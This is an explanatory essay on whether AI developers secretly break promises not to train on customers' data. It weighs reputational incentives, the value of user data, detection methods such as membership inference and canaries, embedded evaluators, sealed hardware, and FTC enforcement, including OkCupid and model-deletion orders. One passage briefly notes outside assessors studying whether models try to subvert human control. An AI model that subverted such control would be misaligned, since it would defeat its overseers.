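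Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that by 3 December the companies had made a new deal that kept OpenAI's models in the tool. OpenAI was a supplier, not a customer, and it competes with xAI, so its motives may have been mixed. The new contract may also protect it better than the old one. Still, OpenAI had publicly accused its partner's owner of breaking contracts, and about three months later it was doing business with that partner again. If the lost customers in the first example came back after a year, the threshold would fall from $0.3 billion to about $0.11 billion.

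Large buyers have more ways to make a threat to leave credible. They can split their work between developers, or run an openly available model on their own computers. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and a large customer could negotiate a similar clause. Losing one such customer would also show in a developer's accounts. A consumer can leave more easily, but the developer loses perhaps $20 a month, so consumers matter only if many leave at once.

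### The company values its distant future

The discount factor combines ordinary interest with the chance that the company will still be in business. At 10 per cent interest, *δ* = 0.8 means that the company expects an 88 per cent chance of surviving each year, and *δ* = 0.5 means a 55 per cent chance. A 55 per cent chance would be strange for a maker of washing machines, but less so for an AI developer that expects a race to end within a few years, with one company far ahead or the market transformed. Such a developer may care little about what customers will think of it in a decade.

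The reputational argument would fail if everyone knew when the AI race would end. As Klein and Leffler explain, a firm in its last year has no future sales to lose, so it will cheat, and customers who know this will not pay for honesty. The firm therefore gains nothing by being honest the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the present. This reasoning requires a known final date. If the end is merely likely to come at some point, future sales can still keep a firm honest, and nobody knows when an AI race would end.

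Klein and Leffler also point out that a firm expecting demand to grow needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because it has more to lose. If *δ* is 0.5 but the company's profits grow by half each year, the threshold doubles from $0.12 billion to $0.24 billion. A developer in a race also needs next year's revenue to pay for next year's computers. But the race raises *g* too, because even a slightly better model may be worth a great deal to a company trying to get ahead. On balance, a company that believes it is near the end of a race probably has less reason to keep its promises than its published long-term plans suggest.

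Kreps's argument that a company's name can be sold gives even owners with short horizons some reason to protect its reputation. SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, which PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) put at about 30 times its annual revenue, and proof that Cursor had deceived its customers might well have reduced the price. But a buyer can't lower its offer because of a breach it doesn't know about, and it may not want the name. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the sale was complete, and by December its tool was called Grok Build. SpaceX cannot resell a reputation it has stopped using, though it now has its own name at stake. A buyer may also value a company for its data. PitchBook expected SpaceX to use Cursor's usage records and coding data to improve the Grok models, which would be a breach only if Cursor had promised customers otherwise.

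Long contracts give developers more reason to consider the future when dealing with business customers. A bank that would probably renew for ten years is worth a lot of future profit. Consumers typically pay by the month or not at all, and a developer that is unsure of keeping them has less to lose by breaking its promises to them.

### Those who decide bear the cost

Individuals make a company's decisions, and their incentives can differ from those of its shareholders. Suppose the head of a training team owns 0.01 per cent of the company in the first example. Discovery would cost the company $1 billion and her $100,000, so with a 30 per cent chance of discovery her expected loss is $30,000. A larger bonus for a better model would tempt her to break the promise even if the shareholders could expect to lose far more than they gained. She may also have changed jobs by the time anyone finds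 out.

Giving managers more shares is a poor remedy if they can manipulate the information that moves the share price. *Corporate Honesty*, a paper on a behavioural model of managers, argues that pay tied to the share price then fails to align their interests with shareholders'. This can happen when a developer secretly breaks a data promise. The AI model improves, the share price rises, and a manager can sell before the breach becomes public.

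In some respects, individuals have more to fear from a broken promise than their company does. The company can survive a fine and an apology, while the person who approved the breach may lose her job and struggle to find another. Engineers who would get no bonus from the breach have little reason to risk their reputations for it. Companies can use this reluctance by requiring several people to approve any new source of training data, so that no team can break a promise on its own.

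Business customers can ask for such controls in their contracts and demand a named executive responsible for those controls, and they have someone to complain to. Consumers have to rely on whatever controls the company sets up for its own reasons, so for them this premise depends heavily on how well the company is run.

### The data is worth less than the business at risk

The company in the first example would need to gain more than $0.3 billion from breaking its promise to end up better off. Extra profit of $60 million a year, starting now and lasting for ever, would be worth exactly $0.3 billion, and is only 3 per cent of the company's yearly profit. If rivals caught up after a year, the breach would have to raise that year's profit by 15 per cent. The temptation to break the promise depends on how much training on customers' data improves the developer's model.

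Coding sessions seem especially useful because programmers correct the model's mistakes as they work. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, trained a code-completion model on the work of programmers at Tencent Cloud. Their system compared the model's suggestion with the code that remained once the programmer had moved on, and treated the final code as the right answer. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. Among users outside Tencent it rose from 25.0 to 37.6 per cent, so one group's corrections improved the service for another. In a separate test, performance generally kept improving as the team increased the number of examples from 30,000 to 200,000. The team concluded that such data could keep competitors out.

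Other companies report gains too. GitHub said that training on Microsoft employees' Copilot sessions had increased acceptance rates in several programming languages. Augment Code's *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* claimed an improvement as large as that from doubling the model's size, though the company was promoting its own product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, says that Cursor uses billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions to update its model as often as every five hours. In a controlled comparison, the updated model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in users' code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. These gains are much smaller than Tencent's, but Cursor may be able to repeat them often. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* calls users' contributions to such sessions "data labor".

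The evidence on ordinary conversations is more mixed. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study for Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations and found that in 26.5 per cent of their messages, users tried a request again and included some feedback. Models trained on such conversations followed instructions better, but only if the researchers carefully filtered out poor examples. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on 14,000 conversations. One model's score on a test of general helpfulness rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent, and another's rose by eight points, but the second model got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions.

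Standard tests may understate how useful users' feedback is. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked models to correct their answers with and without a real user's comments. With the comments, a large model fixed 89 per cent of the problems and a small one fixed 53 per cent. Without them, the figures were 70 and 26 per cent. When only the answer written with feedback had solved the problem, an automated judge preferred it just 34 to 54 per cent of the time. The experiment tested revision, not training, and the researchers' checks agreed only weakly with the automated scoring of the real conversations. Feedback that improves one answer also doesn't always help with later ones, and *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that a user's reply may give no reliable basis for a lasting change to the model.

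Customers' data is valuable on this evidence, but *g* is only the value the forbidden data adds to what the company can get honestly, and the company has good alternatives. Tencent's main training set contained 50,000 examples, less than 2 per cent of the completion requests its programmers made in a day. A developer with millions of users can collect that many from people who have not opted out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI can use data from individual users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless they opt out. A company that wants more data can often revise its terms, as GitHub did, without breaking any promise.

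Developers can also create their own training material. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor trains mainly in simulated coding environments, which have worked very well, although simulating the user remains difficult. SiliconANGLE reported that Cursor trained a later version of its model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute major recent gains to more computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. These methods do not completely replace customers' data, but they reduce what a company gains by stealing it.

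A developer that has promised not to train on customers' conversations may have several years of them stored, and it could train on all of them at once. This makes a breach more tempting than cheating in Klein and Leffler's model, since a restaurant, for example, can cheat only on the hamburgers it sells before customers catch on. Short retention periods therefore limit how much a company could gain by breaking its promise, and they also protect customers from intruders.

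The consumer data that a developer has promised not to train on is mostly the chats of people who opted out. These probably resemble the chats of people who did not, so the developer has little reason to use them, even though it would probably get away with it. Business data is more tempting because it includes private code and working documents that the public internet lacks, and a developer that has promised not to train on any of it has no large supply of similar data to use instead. But a large customer such as a bank is also more likely to discover a broken promise, and better able to sue or leave. The reputational argument is weakest for small firms that send a developer valuable private material under business terms but have no auditors, no negotiated contract and no lawyers available to pursue a claim.

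## Whether a secret breach would be discovered

A small firm with no auditors depends on somebody else to discover that a developer has secretly trained on its data. The chance of discovery is *p* in the incentive formula. Customers can look for traces in the model, but the better evidence is usually inside the developer's company, where only employees, courts, regulators and auditors are likely to see it.

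### Looking for a text in a finished model

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It relies on a model's tendency to assign a higher probability to text it has trained on than to similar text it has not. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to spot such differences and showed that this could work against classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services.

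Large language models proved much harder to test. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried the existing methods on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. In most settings the methods barely beat guessing. One reason is that a large model is trained on an enormous amount of text but only a few times on each piece, so a single document leaves little trace. Another is that a document outside the training data may share long passages with one inside it.

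Those methods took little computing power, so one that used more might have succeeded. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one of the strongest in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The tester trains many models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the suspect model resembles. The team trained more than 4,000 such models. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen text that was not used in training. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Under typical training conditions, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70 for models of six sizes. For one small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the team trained it on half as many texts, using each twice, so developers who train on the same text more than once are somewhat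 easier to catch.

The newest methods have not done better. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, and the best reached an average AUC of 0.68. The result was about the same for post-training, the late stage in which a developer would probably use customers' chats.

A test with an AUC of 0.68 gives weak evidence about any single document. If the scores of used and unused texts form two overlapping bell curves, a test that wrongly flags one in five unused texts will catch about 43 per cent of the used ones. A customer who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the developer had trained on her document should raise that to only about 19 per cent after a positive result. If the test wrongly flags only one in a hundred unused texts, it will catch about 5 per cent of the used ones.

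In practice she would not know the rate of false alarms either. To measure it, she would have to see how the same model behaved when trained without her document, and Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, point out that nobody outside the company can retrain a large model. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe how an accused company could defend itself in court by demonstrating a few false alarms. These are easy to find because the tests often flag unused texts that closely resemble used ones, and a firm's tenancy agreement resembles thousands of others.

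Customers with many documents have a better chance of detecting a breach, because many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on large models if the tester pools documents. However, a test may detect only that two sets of documents differ in date or style. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the used and unused texts, the AUC of some methods moved by as much as 0.42. A firm that planned ahead could avoid this problem by randomly choosing half of its similar documents to send to the developer and keeping the rest. If the model later assigned clearly higher probabilities to the half that the firm had sent, luck would be an unlikely explanation. But the firm needs to see those probabilities, and a chatbot shows only its answers.

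### Canaries and exposure

A customer can plant unique invented text, which researchers call a canary, in its data. Zhang and colleagues accept canaries as sound evidence because a customer who picks the text at random can calculate the chance of a false alarm.

*The Secret Sharer* (2018), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, introduced a measure for this called exposure. The tester draws the secret part of the canary from a set of candidates, waits until training is over, and ranks every candidate by the probability the model assigns to it. Then

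exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary).

Suppose a firm sends the developer a memo containing the words "the boiler room code is" and six random digits. There are a million possible codes, so if the true code ranks first, its exposure is log₂ of a million, or 19.9, the highest possible. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 10, and if it ranks in the middle, its exposure is 1. A model that had never seen the memo would put the true code in the top thousand only one time in a thousand. In general, the chance of an exposure of *e* or more by luck is 2⁻ᵉ. The firm has to allow for the number of canaries it plants, because with 100 there is almost a 10 per cent chance that at least one will reach an exposure of 10 by luck.

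*The Secret Sharer* was written for developers who want to test their own models, and its team used the method on Smart Compose, a Google system trained on billions of sequences. An outside customer without access to the model's probabilities has a harder job, because it can only ask the model to complete the sentence about the boiler room. A correct answer at the first attempt would be very strong evidence, but models often fail to recite text they have trained on. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of canaries in fine-tuning, compares the likelihoods of different codes because this can reveal slight memorisation even when the model's answers show none.

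If the canary does turn up, the customer has proved that it reached the training data, but not how. An employee may have pasted the memo into a personal account with training switched on, or sent feedback that gave the developer permission to use the conversation. To prove a breach of promise, the customer should therefore put each canary in only one account and record that account's settings. Failing to find the canary proves little, because the developer may have trained on the memo without the model retaining the code, or may have stripped out strings of digits to protect privacy.

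Developers can also train on customers' data without using customers' words. A developer might have a model summarise conversations, turn them into practice problems, or record only which answers customers accepted. A summary of the memo, for example, would probably leave out the boiler room code. Shi and colleagues note that most membership tests look for exact wording, and Duan and colleagues found that even small edits to a text could change their results.

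An invented fact might survive where a code would not. The firm could mention a fictitious supplier, choosing its town and product at random from two lists of 32, which gives 1,024 combinations and a maximum exposure of 10. Even this fails if the developer takes only general lessons from many customers, such as how lawyers like a contract laid out or which repairs fixed a bug. Those lessons are probably most of what a developer wants from customers' data, so the most useful kind of secret training is also the hardest for outsiders to detect.

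### Employees who know

To train on forbidden data, somebody has to copy it from the systems that serve customers to the ones used for training, and somebody has to remove the filter that excludes customers who refused. Other people decide how much of each dataset to use, read samples to check their quality, and measure whether the new model is better. Dozens of employees may handle the data at a large developer, but most of them see a file name and some text, with nothing to indicate who consented. Only two or three might understand that the company is breaking a promise.

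The chance that a secret breach is discovered depends heavily on how many people know about it. If *n* people know, and each has an independent chance *q* of speaking out in any year, the chance that at least one does so within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿᵗ. If *q* is 2 per cent, the chance of exposure within three years is 26 per cent when five people know and 84 per cent when thirty do. The 2 per cent is invented, and real employees influence one another, so their chances are not independent. One engineer's refusal may embolden the rest, while a team that has all taken part has a common reason to keep quiet.

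Automation is probably reducing the number of people who would know about a breach. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, AI "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development, though none of it was fully autonomous. When a company has an AI agent assemble a dataset, fewer people are involved who could later testify about it, although the agent's logs may help an investigator.

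Whistleblower law protects some employees who report a breach. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, forbids employers from punishing staff for reporting a suspected violation of the law to a public authority or to a superior. Breaking a promise about data use is probably such a violation, since deceiving customers is illegal. Federal law also allows an employee to reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation. Neither rule does much to protect someone who gives internal documents to a newspaper.

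SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, protects staff who work on critical safety incidents, but only if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 itself. It would not protect someone who reported that the company had trained on a law firm's contracts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of large penalties, but only for violations of securities law, so the company would have to have misled its investors as well as its customers. The European Union's whistleblower directive is more relevant because it covers breaches of data-protection law and, under certain conditions, protects people who go public. It may not help, though, when the misused data is a firm's program code and contains nothing personal.

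Protection from dismissal doesn't remove the other risks of speaking out. AI researchers hold valuable shares and work in a small industry where future employers will hear what they did. OpenAI used to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise it. It dropped the practice in 2024, after journalists reported it. Even so, employees are probably the people most likely to reveal a large, deliberate breach. The inquiry at Cursor, for example, began with the company's own engineers.

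### Lawsuits, regulators and leaks

A court can order a company to hand over internal messages and files, which are far better evidence than any test on a model. Authors who sued Meta over its use of their books obtained messages in which employees discussed downloading pirated copies. Lawsuits can also reveal facts unrelated to the complaint, because witnesses have to answer questions under oath.

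An American court will normally dismiss a customer's claim before any documents change hands unless the customer can state facts that make it plausible, which is hard to do with only a vague suspicion. Many consumer contracts also send disputes to private arbitration, which usually involves less disclosure and less publicity. A lawsuit is therefore good at confirming a breach that somebody has already partly uncovered. Evidence from a canary or a membership test might be enough to start a lawsuit even if it is too weak to prove the breach.

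Regulators can demand documents without a lawsuit. The US Federal Trade Commission can compel a company to answer questions, and European data-protection authorities can enter its premises and inspect personal data. But regulators have few staff for the number of companies they oversee, and they tend to open investigations in response to complaints or news reports. They can also be slow. Twelve years passed between the dating site OkCupid's transfer of users' data and the charge against it.

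Developers' published disclosures give regulators few leads. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquires data. OpenAI had said that it trained its o3 and o4-mini models partly on information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". That statement would be true whether or not those users included people who had refused to let OpenAI train on their data. The EU now requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train new general-purpose models, and the template includes a question about users' interactions. A developer that trains lawfully on data from consenting consumers would answer yes, so a business customer could not tell from the answer whether its own data had been used.

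Discovery through a leak depends mostly on luck. An intruder might steal a training set and publish it, or a model might reproduce a long passage from a private document. Zhang and colleagues consider such reproduction one sound kind of proof that a model was trained on the document. But models are most likely to reproduce text that appears many times in their training data, and a confidential memo usually doesn't appear that often.

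### Auditors and embedded assessors

Large customers often ask a developer for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines the developer's controls over data. The report can show that few employees have access to stored prompts. But the developer chooses which areas beyond security the report covers, and the accountant tests a sample of controls and does not normally trace training data back to its sources.

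An auditor with access to the training data could run a much more powerful test by opening several business accounts, planting canaries in them, and later searching the training files for the exact words. This needs no statistics and doesn't depend on what the model has memorized. The search is practical even for very large collections. Shi and colleagues indexed the whole training data of each OLMo 2 model and looked up sequences of 13 word fragments in it. A dishonest company could hide some of its files or rewrite the data first, but that would require more people to take part in the deception.

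In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outsiders more access than either company had given before. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. The six evaluators have company equipment, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in certain categories and, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports, it decides what falls within those categories.

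According to 春夏冬, the agreement excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Excluding customer data is reasonable, because a bank that has been promised confidentiality would not want six more people reading its prompts. But it means that the evaluators with the best access to Anthropic cannot examine the data covered by the company's promises to customers. They might still ask employees how the filters work, or notice a suspicious dataset while watching a model train.

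OpenAI's arrangement has fewer formal exclusions, but it gives assessors less access in practice. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they may receive "training and evaluation data" where an assessment needs it, but the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas of study, all concerned with whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment tests and says the access is not "employee-like". OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be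 enough* (2026), researchers said the programme fell far short of what the company had promised.

An assessor at OpenAI who reads transcripts from a training run could come across a customer's private code. To know whether that was a breach, he would have to find out whose code it was and what the customer had agreed to, which is not part of his job. Publishing the discovery would be hard too. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

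METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is reasonable if METR is independent and competent. Funding complicates that trust for some other evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly, although Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI.

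These programmes could be extended to data use with few additions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators are expected to verify that a company is "keeping its safety commitments", and that there are no standards yet for what they should see. Evaluators could check commitments about data in the same way, using test accounts so that no real customer's documents were exposed. None of the announced assessments includes such checks.

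### Promises that customers can check

A different approach is to arrange matters so that the developer cannot easily misuse the data, or so that customers can tell if it has the means to. The main arrangements differ in what they prove:

| Arrangement | What it proves | What the customer must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Zero retention under a contract | Nothing about the developer's conduct | The developer's word, and its definition of "retention" |
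| A model on the customer's own machines | That data stays in the building, if the customer controls the network | The software that runs the model, and the customer's own staff |
| Sealed hardware | That a particular version of the software received the prompt | The chip maker, whoever inspected the software, and the physical security of the server |

Zero retention gives the customer a clear legal claim if the developer keeps a copy, but no way of finding out that it has.

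A customer that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers has the strongest protection. It can disconnect the machines from the internet, so it doesn't matter whether the developer is honest. But the customer needs suitable hardware and people to maintain it, and it can't use models that their developers don't release for download, such as Claude. If a cloud company owns the machines, the customer has to trust that company instead of the developer.

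Sealed hardware is meant to give similar assurance on a computer that somebody else owns. The best-known example is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Each server contains a chip with a secret key. When the server starts, the chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software being loaded and signs the fingerprint with its key. The user's phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a public log of the software that Apple has released. The phone sends the request only if they match, and encrypts it so that only that server can read it. Apple designed the software to delete the request after answering, and left out the tools that administrators normally use to look inside a running machine. In 2025, Meta announced a similar system for WhatsApp, and Google announced one for its own AI features.

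This process, called remote attestation, establishes which software is running, but someone has to read that software to find out whether the company is keeping its promises. A company could truthfully attest to a program that copies every prompt to a training server, and customers would be protected only if an inspector noticed. Apple publishes the software for inspection, along with the source code of some important parts, and pays researchers who find flaws.

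The hardware can also fail. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract secret keys from sealed systems on Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with such keys can forge the attestation. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and chip makers generally don't promise protection against attackers who have it. This gap is serious because the party the customer wants protection from may own the server. Developers could narrow it by placing the machines in a data centre run by another company, so that two companies would have to collude to carry out the attack.

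Sealed hardware also makes it harder for a developer to look for misuse, which was Anthropic's reason for keeping prompts for 30 days. A developer can put automatic safety checks inside the sealed system, but its staff can't review suspicious conversations unless the software releases some of them, and customers would then want to know exactly which ones. Sealed hardware appeals to a customer without auditors because her phone or computer checks the system automatically.

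## What the law does when a data promise is broken

Few customers can use audits or sealed hardware, so most have to rely on the law to give a developer a reason to keep its word. In the incentive formula, the law appears mainly as *F*, the legal cost to the developer if a breach is discovered, though investigations and lawsuits can also raise *p* by exposing a breach. The size of *F* depends on who brings the case and under which law.

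| Route | Who can bring a case | What they must show | Usual remedy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The customer | A promise in the contract, a breach and a loss | Compensation | Liability caps, arbitration and proof of loss |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A misleading statement or omission that matters to customers | An order about future conduct | Little or no money for a first offence |
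| Privacy suits | Customers, often as a group | A highly offensive intrusion | Damages | Years of litigation, and arbitration clauses |
| European data protection law | Regulators, and the people the data describes | Use of personal data without a legal basis, or for an incompatible purpose | Fines, orders and compensation | Slow enforcement, and no cover for purely commercial data |
| Securities law | Investors and the securities regulator | A false statement that matters to investors, usually made knowingly or recklessly | Damages and penalties | Proof of intent; customers get nothing |

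### Suing under the contract

A customer can sue for breach of contract if the promise was part of her contract. Businesses can usually show this easily. Anthropic's contract with business customers, for example, bars it from training on their content. Consumers may have only a privacy policy, and American courts have disagreed about whether such a policy is a contract or just a description of what the company does.

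The customer must then prove a loss. Damages for breach of contract aim to put her where she would have been if the company had kept its promise, and a person whose chats were used to train a model is usually no poorer for it. A law firm that lost a client over the breach could put a figure on the harm, but it would struggle to do so if its documents only made a model slightly better at drafting leases. Courts can sometimes make a company hand over its gains instead, but they rarely do this for a breach of contract.

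Standard terms limit the claim further. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have capped its liability at $100 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is more. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. The terms have also required most American consumers to arbitrate disputes individually unless they opted out soon after signing up, and few lawyers would take on a $240 claim.

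A bank can negotiate a higher cap on the developer's liability for breaches of confidentiality, or a fixed sum for each breach so that it doesn't have to prove a loss. A small firm on standard terms can do neither, but it may have a claim under trade secret law. A court can then award it the developer's gains, and up to double damages if the misuse was deliberate. The firm would have to show that its information was valuable because it was secret, that it had taken reasonable care to protect it, and that the developer had used it without permission. A pricing formula may meet these tests, but a routine tenancy agreement probably would not.

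### The FTC and deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC uses it as a general privacy law. In *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond*, the lawyers Freeman and Bowling (2026) describe deception as a statement or omission about a material fact that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably. A fact is material if it would affect consumers' choice of product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money, which is the main problem with contract claims.

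Only the FTC can sue under section 5. A customer can complain to the agency but cannot make it act. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, some of which also let consumers sue.

The FTC has limited power to make companies pay for breaking a data promise. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not recover victims' losses or offenders' profits through its usual route to federal court. The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route if it shows that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can also seek fines from companies that break an earlier order, as Facebook did before its $5 billion settlement, or that break certain specific rules, such as those on children's data. A company that breaks its own promise for the first time, without breaking an order or one of these rules, will usually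 not face a fine.

### OkCupid and Clarifai

In 2014, for example, the dating site OkCupid said in its privacy policy that it would share personal information only with service providers, business partners and sister companies, unless the law required disclosure or it had first told users and let them opt out.

In September 2014, Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the facial recognition company Clarifai, emailed one of OkCupid's founders to ask for data. He had "just realized that OKCupid must have a HUGE amount of awesome data", according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* alleges that OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million users' photos, along with demographic and location information. OkCupid's president and its chief technology officer helped arrange the transfer.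 Clarifai paid nothing, did no work for OkCupid and signed no agreement limiting how it used the photos.

Clarifai was not in any of the groups listed in the privacy policy. The FTC says the transfer happened because OkCupid's founders had personally invested in Clarifai. They had sold OkCupid to Match three years earlier, so they may have had more to gain from Clarifai's success than to lose from damage to OkCupid's reputation.

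The New York Times reported in 2019 that Clarifai had used the photos, and the article prompted the FTC to investigate. According to the complaint, OkCupid told users who asked about this that "any implication that OkCupid released users' information" to Clarifai was false. The FTC had to go to court to make OkCupid hand over information, and it accused the companies of trying to obstruct the investigation.

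On 30 March 2026, eleven and a half years after the transfer, the FTC charged OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas with deception and announced a settlement the same day. The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids them from misrepresenting how OkCupid collects, uses, shares or deletes personal information. The order covers OkCupid and any dating service that succeeds it, but not Match's other services, such as Tinder and Hinge.

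The order lasts 20 years from the day the court enters it. Reports differ on the length, and ArentFox Schiff's *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* gives both 10 and 20 years. The 10-year period covers the companies' duties to report changes in their structure and create certain records. The order needed a judge's approval, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in April 2026.

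OkCupid paid no fine or refunds, and the order does not require anyone to delete anything. Unlike many earlier FTC orders, it also does not require a privacy compliance programme, according to lawyers cited in The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). It mostly forbids OkCupid from doing what was already illegal. The main difference is that a further deception would be contempt of court, which a judge can punish severely.

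Although the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, the company certified to the agency on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not passed the data on. Trahan said that the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place", and an FTC spokesman called the issue "completely baseless". Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. Any models it trained soon after the transfer were probably obsolete by 2026, so it may have lost little by deleting them.

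An AI developer that expected the same treatment would count only its lawyers' fees as *F*, so nearly all the deterrence would have to come from customers.

### Model deletion orders

The FTC has sometimes gone further and made a company destroy models built on wrongly obtained data. An early case concerned Everalbum, which made a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, Everalbum told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they switched the feature on. But it was on by default for everyone outside three American states and the European Union, and they could not turn it off. Everalbum also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely.

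The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos. The lawyers Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) thought this was the first FTC settlement under section 5 with such a requirement, although a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica had already covered algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the requirement an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest. He contrasted it with earlier cases in which Google was fined $170 million and Facebook $5 billion, but both kept the technology they had improved with the data.

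Other companies later accepted similar terms, including Weight Watchers and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. In 2024 the FTC accused Avast of selling its users' browsing histories to more than 100 companies, even though its software was supposed to protect them from online tracking. Avast had to delete the data and any models or software developed with it. It also agreed to pay $16.5 million. Freeman and Bowling report that $15.3 million of this went to 103,152 people, or about $148 each.

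A model deletion order may deter a breach more than a fine, because it takes away what the company broke its promise to get. It can also take away much more. The Everalbum order covered any model developed "in whole or in part" with the users' biometric data. Under an order with the same wording, an AI developer that got 1 per cent of a model's training data from customers who had refused to let it be used would lose the whole model, including the value of the other 99 per cent.

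Suppose the company in the first example for the incentive formula also had to delete a model worth $2 billion to it if customers discovered the breach. With a 30 per cent chance of discovery, the expected cost of the breach would rise from $0.3 billion to $0.9 billion. A $2 billion fine would deter the company equally well, but the FTC usually can't impose one for a first offence. Freeman and Bowling say that after the *AMG* ruling the agency signalled that it would rely more on deletion. With a deletion order, the agency also doesn't have to work out how much the data was worth.

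But the FTC has never ordered a leading AI developer to delete its main model. The companies in the cases above settled, so the orders are weak evidence of what a judge would impose on a developer that contested the case. The developer would surely argue that deletion would hurt the businesses that depend on the model, perhaps thousands of them, for something they did not do. It could propose to retrain the model without the forbidden data, which would still be expensive but would keep the service running.

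Delay also weakens the threat. Developers replace their models often, so the model may already be out of use by the time a case ends, though it may have generated training data for its successors. An order limited to the old model might barely affect the developer, but extending it to those successors would be devastating. The regulator would also have trouble checking that the developer had kept no copy.

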